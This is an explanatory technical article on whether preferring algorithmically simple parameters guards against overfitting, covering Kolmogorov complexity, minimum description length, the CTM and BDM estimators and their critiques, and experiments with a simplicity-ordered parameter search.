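# Algorithmically simple parameters as a guard against overfitting

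## What does it mean for fitted parameters to be algorithmically simple?

A statistical or machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Fitting the model means choosing parameters that bring the formula's outputs close to a set of known examples, the training data. Most fitting procedures look for the parameters with the lowest error on those examples. An alternative, with roots in the 1960s theory of computation, is to prefer parameters that fit acceptably and are algorithmically simple, meaning that a short computer program can produce them. Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Probability-guided Supervised Machine Learning on Non-differentiable Spaces*, treated parameters as finite binary strings and searched for simple ones directly. They argued that models fitted this way tend naturally to avoid overfitting.

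### Overfitting and regularisation

Ten measurements, taken at x = 1, 2, …, 10, follow y = 0.5x apart from some noise. To one decimal place, the values are 0.8, 0.6, 1.6, 2.5, 1.9, 3.2, 3.4, 4.6, 4.2 and 5.4. A line through the origin, y = wx, has one parameter, the slope w. The slope with the smallest sum of squared errors is 0.51402…, and its training error (the mean squared distance between the line and the points) is 0.145. The true slope, 0.5, has a slightly higher training error of 0.153.

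A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients. Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, so the training error here drops to zero. Away from the points, however, the curve can be far from the underlying line. At x = 9.5 the curve is at −0.16 and the line is at 4.75, and at x = 11 the curve is at 343.6 and the line is at 5.5.

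This is overfitting. The fit captures accidents of the training data, so its error is much higher on new data than on the training data. The generalisation gap is the expected error on new data minus the training error. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and we test each model on fresh measurements at the same ten values of x, which is about the easiest test available. The expected squared error is 0.160 for the slope 0.5, 0.168 for the least-squares slope and 0.313 for the polynomial. The gaps are 0.007, 0.022 and 0.313 respectively.

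Nannen (2010), in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*, ran a larger version of the experiment. He fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 60 to 300 noisy points from a smooth curve that is not itself a polynomial, then measured the error on 3,000 further points. The test error fell from 18 at degree 0 (a constant) to 2.7 at degree 43. From degree 44 it rose fast and soon exceeded 18, while the fit to the training points kept improving.

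A regulariser is anything in the fitting procedure that favours some parameters for reasons other than training error. One example is a cap on the degree of a polynomial. Another is ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the error, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared parameters. Moving a parameter further from zero then lowers the total only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. A preference for algorithmically simple parameters would also be a regulariser, but we would first have to define "simple".

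### Program length and probability

The standard definition is Kolmogorov complexity. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where U is a fixed universal computer (one that can simulate every other), p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. K(x) is therefore the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Each program must mark its own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. No algorithm can compute K for every string, which is why practical work relies on estimates.

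Compare two strings of 16 bits:

0101010101010101

1001110100010110

Each string has eight zeros and eight ones, and a fair coin produces each with the same probability, 2⁻¹⁶. A program can produce the first by printing "01" eight times, but the only evident way to produce the second is to quote it. At this length the two programs hardly differ in size. If the strings grew to two million digits and the second stayed irregular, the first program would need only a larger repeat count, while the second program would grow by about two million bits.

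Most strings are like the second. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so less than 0.1% of strings can be compressed by more than ten bits, as Nannen notes.

Program length depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proved this result, called the invariance theorem, in the 1960s. For any two suitable universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x. This holds because putting an interpreter for V in front of any program for V gives a program for U, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x.

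The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can outweigh everything else for a string of 16, since one could design a language in which the irregular string above is a one-symbol command. Grünwald warns that the theorem offers little help with small samples, where the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. This is a problem here because the parameters of a small model make a short string. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) cautions more generally that any predictor someone can actually run corresponds to some computable measure of description length, and so has some kind of simplicity bias. Calling parameters simple therefore means little unless one specifies the code used to describe them.

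There is a second route to the same quantity. Feed the universal computer random bits, one coin toss at a time, and ask how likely it is to output x. That chance is the algorithmic probability of x:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that output x.

The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to P(x), so P(x) is at least that large. By the coding theorem, all the longer programs together can raise the total by no more than a constant factor, so K(x) = −log₂ P(x) up to an additive constant. Bédard proves this with a construction that runs all programs in parallel, keeps a running total of the probability of each output, and assigns each output x an address of about −log₂ P(x) bits. Because the probabilities sum to at most 1, there is room for all the addresses. The address of x, together with a fixed routine that decodes it, is a program for x.

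If one string's shortest program is ten bits shorter than another's, a random program is about a thousand times more likely to output the first string, ignoring constants. Researchers can estimate a string's complexity by counting how often random programs output it, and a preference for short programs amounts to a prior probability over strings.

### The two-part code

Simplicity on its own is no guide to fitting. The slope 0 is as simple as a slope can be, and it fits the ten points badly. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, puts simplicity and fit into the same unit. It selects the hypothesis H that minimises

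L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits that describe the data once the hypothesis is known. The second term equals −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis makes probable are cheap. For numerical parameters, Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe the construction as follows: restrict the parameters to a countable grid, give each grid point a probability, and charge minus the logarithm of that probability for using it. The result is a penalty on top of the usual likelihood.

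The ten points are few enough to work through by hand. Suppose sender and receiver both know the x-values and assume Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the data have one decimal place, encoding a residual r takes 3.33 + 4.51r² bits. To send a slope between 0 and 1, the sender first states the number of binary places, k, and then gives the k digits. Bédard describes a self-delimiting code for whole numbers that takes 2⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 bits for k. A slope of 0.5 is 0.1 in binary, which has one place, so it takes 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The least-squares slope to 16 places takes 9 + 16 = 25 bits.

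| Slope | Binary places | Bits for the slope | Bits for the residuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| 0.515625 | 6 | 11 | 39.8 | 50.8 |
| 0.51402… | 16 | 25 | 39.8 | 64.8 |

With the 16-place slope, the residuals take a third of a bit less to encode, but the slope itself takes 23 more bits to state. The middle row uses six places because rounding the least-squares slope to between one and five places gives 0.5 again. Without a model, the ten values, which lie between 0.0 and 6.3, take six bits each, or 60 bits in total. So the slope 0.5 compresses the data, but the 16-place slope does not.

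Grünwald gives the general reason so much precision is wasted. With n data points, parameter values closer together than roughly 1/√n are hard to tell apart, so each parameter needs only about ½ log₂ n bits plus a small constant. For ten points, that is about 1.7 bits plus the constant.

The choice of slope depends on the amount of data. If the same pattern of points repeated, the six-place slope would save about a third of a bit per ten points and would give a shorter total description than 0.5 after around 270 points. Grünwald likewise observes that MDL in general may select more and more complex models as data accumulate.

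The example also favors the two-part code, because the data came from a simple slope. Had the same ten points come from y = 0.514x, the two-part code would still have picked 0.5, and the least-squares slope would have predicted slightly better (by less than 0.008 in mean squared error).

### Few, small, sparse or simple

A model's parameter string is all of its parameters written as bits, at a stated precision, and joined together. The parameters are algorithmically simple when this string has low Kolmogorov complexity, K. This differs from three more familiar kinds of simplicity.

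- **Few parameters.** A million weights that all equal 1 are simple, since a program need only print "1" a million times. One weight with 30 irregular decimal digits costs about 100 bits.
- **Small parameters.** Those million weights have a sum of squares of one million, so ridge regression penalises them heavily. On the ten points above, ridge regression with λ = 20 gives a slope of 0.48864…, which is smaller than 0.5 and much longer to write down.
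- **Sparse parameters.** Suppose 1,000 of a million weights are 1 and the rest are 0. If the ones sit in irregular positions, stating where they are takes about 11,400 bits. The dense vector of ones is far simpler.

The notions overlap. At a fixed precision, fewer irregular numbers make a shorter string, and zeros in a regular pattern compress well. But classical MDL is closer to counting parameters than to measuring K. Rissanen's original criterion, as Nannen sets it out, assigns log₂ √n bits to each parameter whatever its digits are, so 0.5 and 0.51402… get the same number of bits. In the algorithmic version, the number of bits depends on how far the parameters can be compressed. If each model m has the prior probability 2^(−K(m)), as Solomonoff suggested, the most probable model given the data D minimises −log₂ P(D|m) + K(m).

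A two-part code also gives an upper bound on the complexity of the data. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, includes the inequality K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P), up to a constant, for any computable distribution P.

### Simple parameters, simple functions, simple training procedures

A simple function can have complex parameters. In the model y = (a + b)x with a = 0.3184073… and b = 0.5 − a, the function is y = 0.5x, but the parameter string contains every irregular digit of a. Simple parameters do guarantee a simple function if the model's formula is also simple, because a program can plug the parameters into the formula, so the function is never much more complex than the parameter string.

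The distinction between simple parameters and simple functions matters most for neural networks, where many settings of the weights give the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studies the map from a network's weights to the function they compute. Its thesis, as stated in the title, is about the simplicity of the functions. A network can be strongly biased towards simple functions while its weights look like noise, so evidence for such a bias is not yet evidence for preferring simple weights.

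Parameters can also have a short description because of how they were produced. A million weights drawn from a pseudo-random number generator with the seed 42 look patternless, and an ordinary file compressor could barely shrink them, but a few lines of code reproduce every one. Bédard makes the same point with the digits of π. The first ten billion look uniformly random, and a code based on digit frequencies uses four bits for each, but a one-line formula generates them all.

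Trained weights are likewise the output of a program, since the training code produces them from the training data and a random seed. Their K is therefore at most the combined length of the code, data and seed, plus a constant. By this measure a network with a billion weights and a thousand training examples is far simpler than its size suggests, but this doesn't protect against overfitting, because the description contains the training data, including any accidental patterns in it. For example, the ninth-degree polynomial's ten coefficients would take 160 bits at 16 bits each. Describing it as the curve through the ten data points takes only the 60 bits of data plus a short routine, but the curve is just as bad at x = 9.5. Occam bounds, the theoretical guarantees for simple hypotheses, are useful only when the description is much shorter than the data.

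*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues from such bounds that a flexible model with a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity can generalise however many parameters it has. We still need theory and experiment to determine whether preferring simple parameter strings in particular reduces the generalisation gap, and for which models. An answer has to separate three claims: that models with simple parameters generalise well; that simplicity is the reason, rather than something that tends to come with it, such as low precision or fewer parameters in use; and that the effect holds for every class of model. A good result on straight lines is very weak evidence for the third claim.

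## How can the complexity of a set of parameters be measured?

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of every string x. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is above a million. The second program consists of the first one, a short loop, and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. If its total length is less than a million bits, it has printed a string that, by the definition of K, no program that short can print. If it is longer, a larger number gives the same contradiction, because the program's length grows only with the logarithm of the number. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives this proof for a close variant of K, and also proves that no program can give the right value for every string in any infinite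 set.

K can still be approximated from above. We can run every program up to roughly the length of x for t steps and take the length of the shortest one that has printed x. As t grows, this estimate never rises, and in the limit it equals K(x). But we can never be sure that it has reached K(x), because a shorter program that is still running might halt with the output x. Vitányi shows that for every t, infinitely many strings have estimates that are still too high.

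Any working code also gives an upper bound on K(x). If a decoder turns a codeword of L bits back into x, then the decoder and the codeword together form a program that outputs x, so K(x) is at most L plus the length of the decoder. The simplest code lists the parameters one after another, so n weights at q bits each have a K of at most nq bits plus a constant (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs*).

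A short code proves that parameters are simple, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. A theorem of Chaitin's from the 1970s limits when we can prove that no shorter code exists. As *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states it, a formal theory whose theorems are true cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than the theory's own complexity plus a constant.

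### Counting the outputs of small Turing machines

The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) estimates K for very short strings through algorithmic probability. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, used Turing machines with five states and two symbols. Such a machine has a table of ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol, and there are 22 possible instructions. That makes 22¹⁰, or about 26.6 trillion, machines. Each starts on a blank tape, and if it halts, its output is the string on the cells it visited. The estimate is

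CTM(x) = −log₂ (machines that output x / machines that halt)

About 17.5% of the halting machines output "0", which gives it 2.51 bits. The string 01 has a share of 9.96%, or 3.33 bits.

Some machines never halt, so the enumeration needs a cutoff. A four-state machine that is still running after 107 steps will run forever, but the corresponding number for five states was unknown at the time, so the team stopped every machine at 500 steps. As a check, they ran 12.3 billion machines for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500.

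The machines produced 99,608 different strings, including every string shorter than 12 bits and all but two of the 4,096 strings of 12 bits. The ranking from simplest to most complex mostly agrees with intuition. Among strings of seven bits, 0000000 and 1111111 rank as simplest, 0101010 is close behind, and 0001011 is in the last group.

Twelve bits is one parameter at 12-bit precision, or three at four bits, so CTM alone covers only the smallest models. Its values are also more useful for ranking short strings than as literal bit counts. For strings of 12 bits they run from about 25.6 to 37.5, but any such string can be written in 19 bits, with 12 for the string and seven for its length, in the self-delimiting code used above for the slope.

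### Cutting longer strings into blocks

The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends CTM to longer strings. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, cut the string into blocks short enough for the CTM table, and define

BDM(x) = Σ [CTM(bᵢ) + log₂ nᵢ]

where the sum runs over the distinct blocks bᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of times bᵢ occurs. A repeated block adds only the logarithm of its count.

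One of their examples is the string 01 repeated nine times, which has 18 bits. A 12-bit window that moves one bit at a time gives seven blocks: 010101010101 four times and 101010101010 three times. Each has a CTM value of 26.99, so the estimate is 26.99 + 26.99 + log₂ 4 + log₂ 3 = 57.57 bits. Other ways of cutting the same string give very different numbers:

| Blocks | Distinct blocks | BDM (bits) |
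|---|---|---|
| 12 bits, overlapping by 11 | 010101010101 (4 times), 101010101010 (3 times) | 57.57 |
| 12 bits, no overlap, last 6 bits dropped | 010101010101 (once) | 26.99 |
| 2 bits, overlapping by 1 | 01 (9 times), 10 (8 times) | 12.82 |
| 2 bits, no overlap | 01 (9 times) | 6.50 |

The highest estimate is almost nine times the lowest, and more than three times the length of the string.

Changing the block length can also change which of two strings looks more complex. For example, 01 repeated nine times and 001 repeated six times both have 18 bits. With 2-bit blocks and no overlap, the repeated 001 looks more complex, with a BDM of 14.74 against 6.50 for the repeated 01. With 3-bit blocks, the order reverses, and the repeated 001 gets 8.03 while the repeated 01 gets 14.18. Each string looks simple when the block length is a multiple of its period.

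Anyone who ranks candidate parameters by BDM should therefore choose the precision, block length, overlap and treatment of leftover bits in advance, and use the same settings for every candidate. A ranking that changes under another reasonable setting is weak evidence that one candidate is simpler. Searches that try parameters in order of BDM have the same problem.

Without overlap, BDM also ignores the order of the blocks, as Zenil and colleagues point out. For a million 12-bit weights, half with one value and half with another, BDM is at most about 113 bits, whether the two values alternate or follow irregular coin tosses. But in the irregular case, stating the order alone takes about a million bits. Zenil and colleagues' upper bound on K therefore adds a term for the number of possible arrangements, which BDM leaves out. Since there are only 4,096 distinct 12-bit blocks, BDM cannot exceed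 about 186,000 bits for any million 12-bit weights, even if the twelve million bits are pure noise. So BDM can be far too high for short strings and far too low for long ones. An overlapping window makes the order matter again, but Zenil and colleagues warn that it systematically overestimates complexity.

### Compressors and entropy

The usual way to estimate K is to compress the string and measure the length of the result. Most general-purpose compressors exploit repetition. One classic measure, Lempel–Ziv 76 (LZ76), cuts the string into pieces from left to right. Each piece is the longest match with earlier text plus one new symbol. The estimate is the number of pieces times log₂ n, where n is the length of the string. For the repeated 01, the pieces are 0, 1 and the rest, which gives 3 × log₂ 18 = 12.5 bits. The repeated 001 also has three pieces, so the two strings are equally simple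 by this measure.

Shannon entropy depends only on how often each symbol or block occurs. In a string that repeats 01, half the symbols are zeros, so the entropy is one bit per symbol, the maximum for a binary string. If the same string is split into blocks of two, every block is 01 and the entropy is zero. Entropy therefore depends on the block length, as BDM does.

These measures miss regularities that are neither repetition nor uneven frequencies, such as the rule that generates the digits of π. Zenil and colleagues present BDM as a remedy, because CTM can find structure that entropy doesn't detect. For example, they report that 001010110101 has near-maximal entropy but that many small machines produce it. This advantage only applies within single blocks, though. In binary, π seems to contain every 12-bit block equally often, so a long stretch of it should get about the same BDM value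 as a sequence of coin tosses of the same length. Zenil and colleagues describe BDM as behaving like entropy in the worst case.

Compressors are also poorly suited to small models. Soler-Toscano and colleagues observe that compressors typically assign the same value to all strings of up to about 100 bits, and two 16-bit coefficients take up only 32 bits.

On longer strings, a compressor can be a reasonable choice if, as Vitányi requires, the data contain mainly regularities that a good compressor finds and no hidden mathematical constructions such as π. The compressed length is then not much above K. But this condition assumes something about where the data came from, and the way the data are written down can violate this assumption. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi, 2022) gives the extreme example of a simple string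 that most compressors would treat as incompressible once it is encrypted with a pseudo-random number. The same problem could affect network weights that start from a pseudo-random generator. Vitányi also mentions a safer approach that restricts the source of the data to a stated class of models. The probability that the estimate is off by more than k bits then falls exponentially with k, but he notes that the work had not yet produced concrete classes to use.

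### The dispute over CTM and BDM

The main argument for CTM is that its results are stable across different machines. Soler-Toscano and colleagues compared their table with an earlier table of 1,832 strings from four-state machines. The frequencies in the two tables had an r² of 0.99, and the rank correlation was 0.93. They also cite earlier work in which quite different models of computation, such as cellular automata, gave correlated rankings.

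However, high figures on this test are easy to get. Three-bit strings are tens of thousands of times more frequent than typical eight-bit strings, so the shortest strings dominate the r². Both tables also tend to put short strings before long ones, which raises the rank correlation. Candidate parameters at a fixed precision all have the same length, so the overall figures are much weaker evidence in their case. The two tables differed by up to 5.0 bits on the same string, while the CTM values of all 12-bit strings span only about 12 bits.

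Vitányi makes the more basic objection that the coding theorem holds only up to a constant, which CTM drops. In the standard proof, this constant includes the length of a machine that decodes a complicated code. He puts that length at much more than 100 bits, far above the CTM values in the table. He adds that the invariance theorem does not hold for every universal machine. For example, a universal machine that accepts a program only if it is written out twice in a row would double every complexity. In his view, CTM is "only suggestive" and nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

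*A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (March 2020) lists "rebuttal to Paul Vitányi's review" among its keywords. It argues that different methods suit different regimes, and that each relaxes some theoretical conditions to become usable, though some are riskier but more relevant than others.

Vitányi seems right that CTM values are not established estimates of K. The actual error could be small even if the constant in a proof is large, but agreement between small machines doesn't show that it is. Regularisation may not depend on how accurate these estimates are. The frequencies define a computable probability distribution over short strings, and a preference for probable strings is a legitimate prior whether or not it is close to K. Experiments on fitted models are needed to find out whether this prior ranks parameters usefully.

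BDM has drawn more specific criticism in 2026, some of it from its own developers. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation*, by Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, including Zenil and Hernández-Orozco (2026), acknowledges that BDM adds up the complexities of distinct blocks as if the blocks were unrelated. In the worked example, 101010101010 is 010101010101 with every bit flipped, yet it adds another 26.99 bits. The paper proposes "BDM 2.0", which describes some blocks in full and the others relative to them, wherever that is shorter. It proves that finding the best such description is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist, and it offers a roadmap for an implementation rather than a finished one.

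In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) compared BDM with other measures on 200-bit strings. Random sampling almost never produces a simple string, so they used a Monte Carlo method that samples every level of complexity equally. They found that default BDM, with 12-bit blocks and no overlap, is almost entirely a count of distinct blocks (R² = 0.998), because a new block adds at least 25.6 bits while a repeated one adds at most a few. Strings that were simple by BDM were generally simple by LZ76 too, but many strings that were simple by LZ76 were complex by BDM. At this length, LZ76 therefore seems to capture most of the simplicity that BDM captures, and more.

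Whether a vector of equal parameters counts as simple under BDM depends on whether the parameters' precision in bits divides the block length. If a 200-bit vector is filled with copies of the 5-bit parameter 01101, its blocks start at different points in the pattern. This produces five distinct blocks, and BDM is at least 136 bits. If the vector is filled with copies of the 6-bit parameter 011010, every block is the same, and BDM is at most about 42 bits. LZ76 gives 38.2 bits for both vectors.

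### Codes for numbers

The remaining option is to design a code for the parameters by hand, as in the two-part code for the slope. The main decision is how many digits to keep. Suppose the slope lies between 0 and 1 and we round it to a grid with spacing d, which takes log₂(1/d) bits. For the ten points above, moving the slope a distance δ from its least-squares value adds about 1,736δ² bits to the residuals. (This is the 4.51 bits per unit of squared residual, times 385, the sum of the squared x-values.) Rounding to the nearest grid point makes δ² equal to d²/12 on average, so we want the d that minimises

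log₂(1/d) + 1,736d²/12

The best spacing is about 0.071. The slope then takes 3.8 bits, or roughly four binary places, and rounding adds 0.7 bits to the residuals.

With four times as many points of the same kind, the 1,736 becomes four times as large, the best spacing halves, and the best precision for the slope increases by one bit. In general, the best spacing shrinks as 1/√n, which gives the classical ½ log₂ n bits per parameter plus a constant. The constant depends on the allowed range of the slope, the noise and the x-values. For ten points, it accounts for 2.2 of the 3.8 bits.

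A uniform grid gives every slope on it a codeword of the same length. A code that favours round numbers gives them shorter codewords, so its designer has to decide which numbers are round. In the binary code used earlier, 0.5 takes two bits, but 0.1 has no finite binary expansion and takes 25 bits at 16 binary places. A decimal version would take 4.3 bits for 0.1, one for the number of places and 3.3 for the digit. Coding each parameter separately also misses relations between them, such as one being the square of another. The designer can add codewords for fractions, for π or for "same as the previous parameter", but each addition makes some other codewords longer.

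The advantage of these lengths is that a receiver can decode the parameters, so a bit used to describe them is comparable with a bit saved on the residuals. A complexity penalty needs this comparability, though a search that only tries candidates in order of complexity does not. If the penalty counted 26.99 bits for a 12-bit parameter that can be written out in 19, it would favour simple parameters over fit more than the two-part code justifies.

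## What happens when a search tries simple parameters first?

The most direct way to prefer simple parameters is to try them in order of complexity and stop at one that fits. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber did this by running short programs that write out the weights of a neural network. Later work sorted the parameter strings by their estimated complexity. *Algorithmic Probability-Guided Machine Learning on Non-Differentiable Spaces* (Hernández-Orozco, Zenil and colleagues, 2021) is the journal version of this later work. It reports the same experiments and numbers as the 2019 preprint but makes more cautious claims, stating that the approach may require less training data rather than that it does.

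### Sorting the parameter strings

The search works as follows.

1. Fix the precision of the parameters, so that the possible parameter strings form a finite list.
2. Estimate the complexity of every string with CTM or BDM, and sort the list from least to most complex.
3. Go through the list, compute the training cost of each candidate, and remember the one with the lowest cost so far.
4. Stop when the cost is low enough, or after a set number of candidates.

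The order doesn't depend on the data, so one sorted list works for every problem with the same number of bits. The search also needs no gradients, so it works for any model a computer can run. But it is still a brute-force search, because the loss of one candidate doesn't affect which candidate comes next. Each extra bit in the string doubles the length of the list, so two 8-bit parameters give 65,536 candidates and two 16-bit parameters give about 4.3 billion.

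Hernández-Orozco and colleagues argue that this search guards against overfitting because it returns the simplest parameters that satisfy the stopping condition. Overly complex parameters come late in the list, so the search reaches them slowly or not at all. The researchers suggest that the search could itself serve as a regulariser, but accept that it will perform poorly when the right parameters are complex.

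### The role of the stopping rule

This argument only works if the search stops early. The search replaces its stored candidate whenever a later one has a lower cost, so if it runs to the end of the list, it returns the candidate with the lowest training cost, whatever the order. Simplicity then matters only when two candidates have exactly the same cost.

We can see this with the ten points from y = 0.5x plus noise. The candidates are the 65,535 slopes between 0 and 1 with at most 16 binary places, sorted by the number of places and then by size. (This is the order of the hand-made code for slopes, not of BDM.) The search stops at the first slope with a training error of at most 0.16, the variance of the noise. The first slope on the list, 0.5, has an error of 0.153, so the search ends immediately. With a tolerance of 0.15, it continues to the 48th slope, 0.515625. With a tolerance of 0.145,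 no slope is good enough, so the search goes through the whole list and returns 0.51402…, the least-squares slope to 16 places.

To separate the effect of the order from the effect of stopping, we can try the same slopes in random order with the same tolerance of 0.16. About 3.9% of the slopes meet this tolerance, all between 0.495 and 0.533. The random search therefore stops after about 26 candidates on average, at a slope that could be anywhere in that range. The table gives the expected squared error on fresh measurements at the same ten values of x. The last column assumes that the same ten points had come from a line with slope 0.514.

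| Search | Slope returned | Error if the true slope is 0.5 | Error if the true slope is 0.514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest first, tolerance 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| Random order, tolerance 0.16 | 0.495 to 0.533 | 0.172 on average | 0.165 on average |
| Any order, run to the end | 0.51402… | 0.168 | 0.160 |

When the true slope is 0.5, trying simple slopes first gives the best result, and stopping early in a random order is worse than not stopping at all. When the true slope is 0.514, trying simple slopes first gives the worst result. So early stopping keeps the search away from the least-squares slope, but this only improves predictions if the true slope is near the front of the list. (The theoretical guarantee for a stopped search, an Occam bound, depends on how far down the list the search went, whatever the fixed order.)

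We also have to choose the tolerance. In the example we knew the variance of the noise, but we rarely do in practice. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues say there is no general method for finding the right stopping condition, and they list options such as a fixed number of candidates, a target cost, or the error on a separate validation set. With a validation set, some of the protection against overfitting would come from the extra data, as it does when people stop training a neural network once its validation error rises.

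### Two tests with known answers

The first test of the ordered search was a regression with two parameters. The data were 20 noise-free points from

f(a, b) = 0.101010… × a + 0.010101… × b

where the coefficients are in binary and equal 2/3 and 1/3. At eight bits each, the best parameters are 0.10101011 and 0.01010101. This pair has a BDM of 44.3 bits, compared with an average of 47.7 for all pairs, and it is at position 1,026 in a list of 65,281.

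Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe this as nearly 65 times faster. That figure is the length of the list divided by the position of the answer. But a search in random order finds the answer, on average, about halfway through the list, after 32,641 candidates, so the gain is about 32-fold. They also point out that ordinary methods based on squared error solve this problem exactly and efficiently.

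The other test used a pair of differential equations,

dz₁/dt = −θ₁z₁

dz₂/dt = −θ₁z₁ − θ₂z₂

with θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = 1, starting from z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. Each parameter had four bits for the whole part and four for the fraction, which makes the correct string 0101000000010000. It was at position 5,093 of 65,536. Compared with a random order, that is a gain of about 6-fold.

A much cruder measure of simplicity would have done better here. Both parameters are whole numbers in 256 of the candidates, so a search that tried whole numbers first would have reached 5 and 1 within 256 steps. Ranking by BDM put at least 4,837 candidates with a fractional part ahead of that pair. How far the correct parameters' BDM fell below average was also a poor guide to how early they came in the list. The regression parameters were 3.4 bits below average and in the first 1.6% of their list, while the parameters of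 the differential equations were 8.9 bits below average but only in the first 7.8%. The two experiments seem to have used different block settings, since an average 16-bit candidate scores about 48 bits in one and 163 in the other.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues report that two samples were enough to identify θ₁ and θ₂, which they take as support for the view that the search needs little data. However, each sample contains both z₁ and z₂ at a known time. With exact values, z₁ alone determines θ₁, because z₁ = e^(−θ₁t), and z₂ then determines θ₂. One sample is therefore enough in principle for any method, so we can't infer from this result whether trying simple parameters first helped.

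They also tested the search on damaged data. Each pair of outputs was a string of 16 bits, and they flipped between one and eight of these bits at random in every sample. They used sets of five, seven and ten samples, and averaged the results over ten sets of each size. The inferred parameters stayed close to 5 and 1 until four or five bits were flipped, or more than a quarter of the data. This is the only test of the ordered search on noisy data, so it is the most relevant to overfitting. But they didn't run any other search or estimator on the same data, so the tolerance could come from the simplicity order, the cost function, or having only two parameters.

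Overfitting could hardly occur in the other tests because their data had no noise, so the parameters with the lowest training error were also the best ones for new data, apart from rounding. Those tests measured search speed by how early a known answer appears in a list. None of the experiments tested whether a simple-first order leads to lower error on new data than another order.

### The cost function and the K(M) penalty

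The training cost in these experiments was not the usual squared distance. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues used the conditional complexity K(y|ŷ), the length of the shortest program that turns the model's prediction ŷ into the true value y. They estimated it with a version of BDM that counts the blocks of y that ŷ lacks. The total cost was

J = Σ K(yᵢ|ŷᵢ)²

This cost function jumps up and down as the parameters change. On the regression, gradient descent did worse than drawing 5,000 random points and keeping the best, even when it was confined to a small region around the solution.

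The squares are hard to justify. The only reason that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give is consistency with commonly used cost functions. In ordinary regression, squared error makes sense because, with Gaussian noise, the bits needed for a residual grow with its square. But K is already a number of bits, so the corresponding cost is the plain sum of the K values. The journal version even contains a derivation to this effect. It shows that the complexity of an ideal model, one that fits every example, is at most

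Σ K(yᵢ|ŷᵢ) + K(M)

plus a constant, where M is the current model. There are no squares in this bound.

Squaring the number of unexplained bits in each example can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model leaves 10 bits unexplained in one example and none in another, while a second model leaves 6 bits in each. The totals are 10 and 12 bits, so the first model explains more. The sums of squares are 100 and 72, so the second model ranks first when the bits are squared.

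The derivation also suggests a different way to use simplicity, which is to add the complexity of the model to the cost. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues define this penalised cost as

J + λK(M)

which has the same form as ridge regression, with K(M) in place of the sum of squared parameters. They argue that the penalty is general enough to make any model with a cost function more plausible, and that it can be combined with other regularisers. Because K(M) is not smooth, gradient methods cannot minimise the penalised cost, and they suggest the ordered search instead.

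Searching simple parameters first works well with a complexity penalty, because the penalty can determine when to stop. For the ten points, the two-part code supplies the value of λ. One unit of mean squared error adds 45.1 bits to the description of the residuals, so λ, the penalty for each bit in the description of the slope, is 1/45.1, or 0.022, units of error. The slope 0.5 takes two bits and has a penalised error of 0.153 + 2 × 0.022 = 0.197. Slopes with four or more binary places take at least nine bits, so their penalty alone is at least 0.198. The search can therefore stop after the seven slopes with up to three places, because no later slope can have a lower penalised error.

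This is a more principled stopping rule than a tolerance, though it still depends on the assumed noise and the chosen code. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues leave λ to be tuned on data. None of their experiments uses the penalty, so their results aren't evidence for or against it.

### Experiments that did use held-out data

Some of their other experiments do measure accuracy on new data, but they compare very different methods. In one, the classifiers had to identify which of eleven elementary cellular automata had produced a 32 × 32 pixel image. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The algorithmic classifier stores one 16 × 16 pattern for each automaton and assigns an image to the pattern that leaves the fewest bits unexplained.

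Hernández-Orozco and colleagues report that this classifier reached a test accuracy of 98.1% after training on 275 images. Four plain neural networks overfitted severely, with accuracies of 96 to 100% on the training images but only 39 to 40% on the test images. A network designed specifically for cellular automata reached 98.8%.

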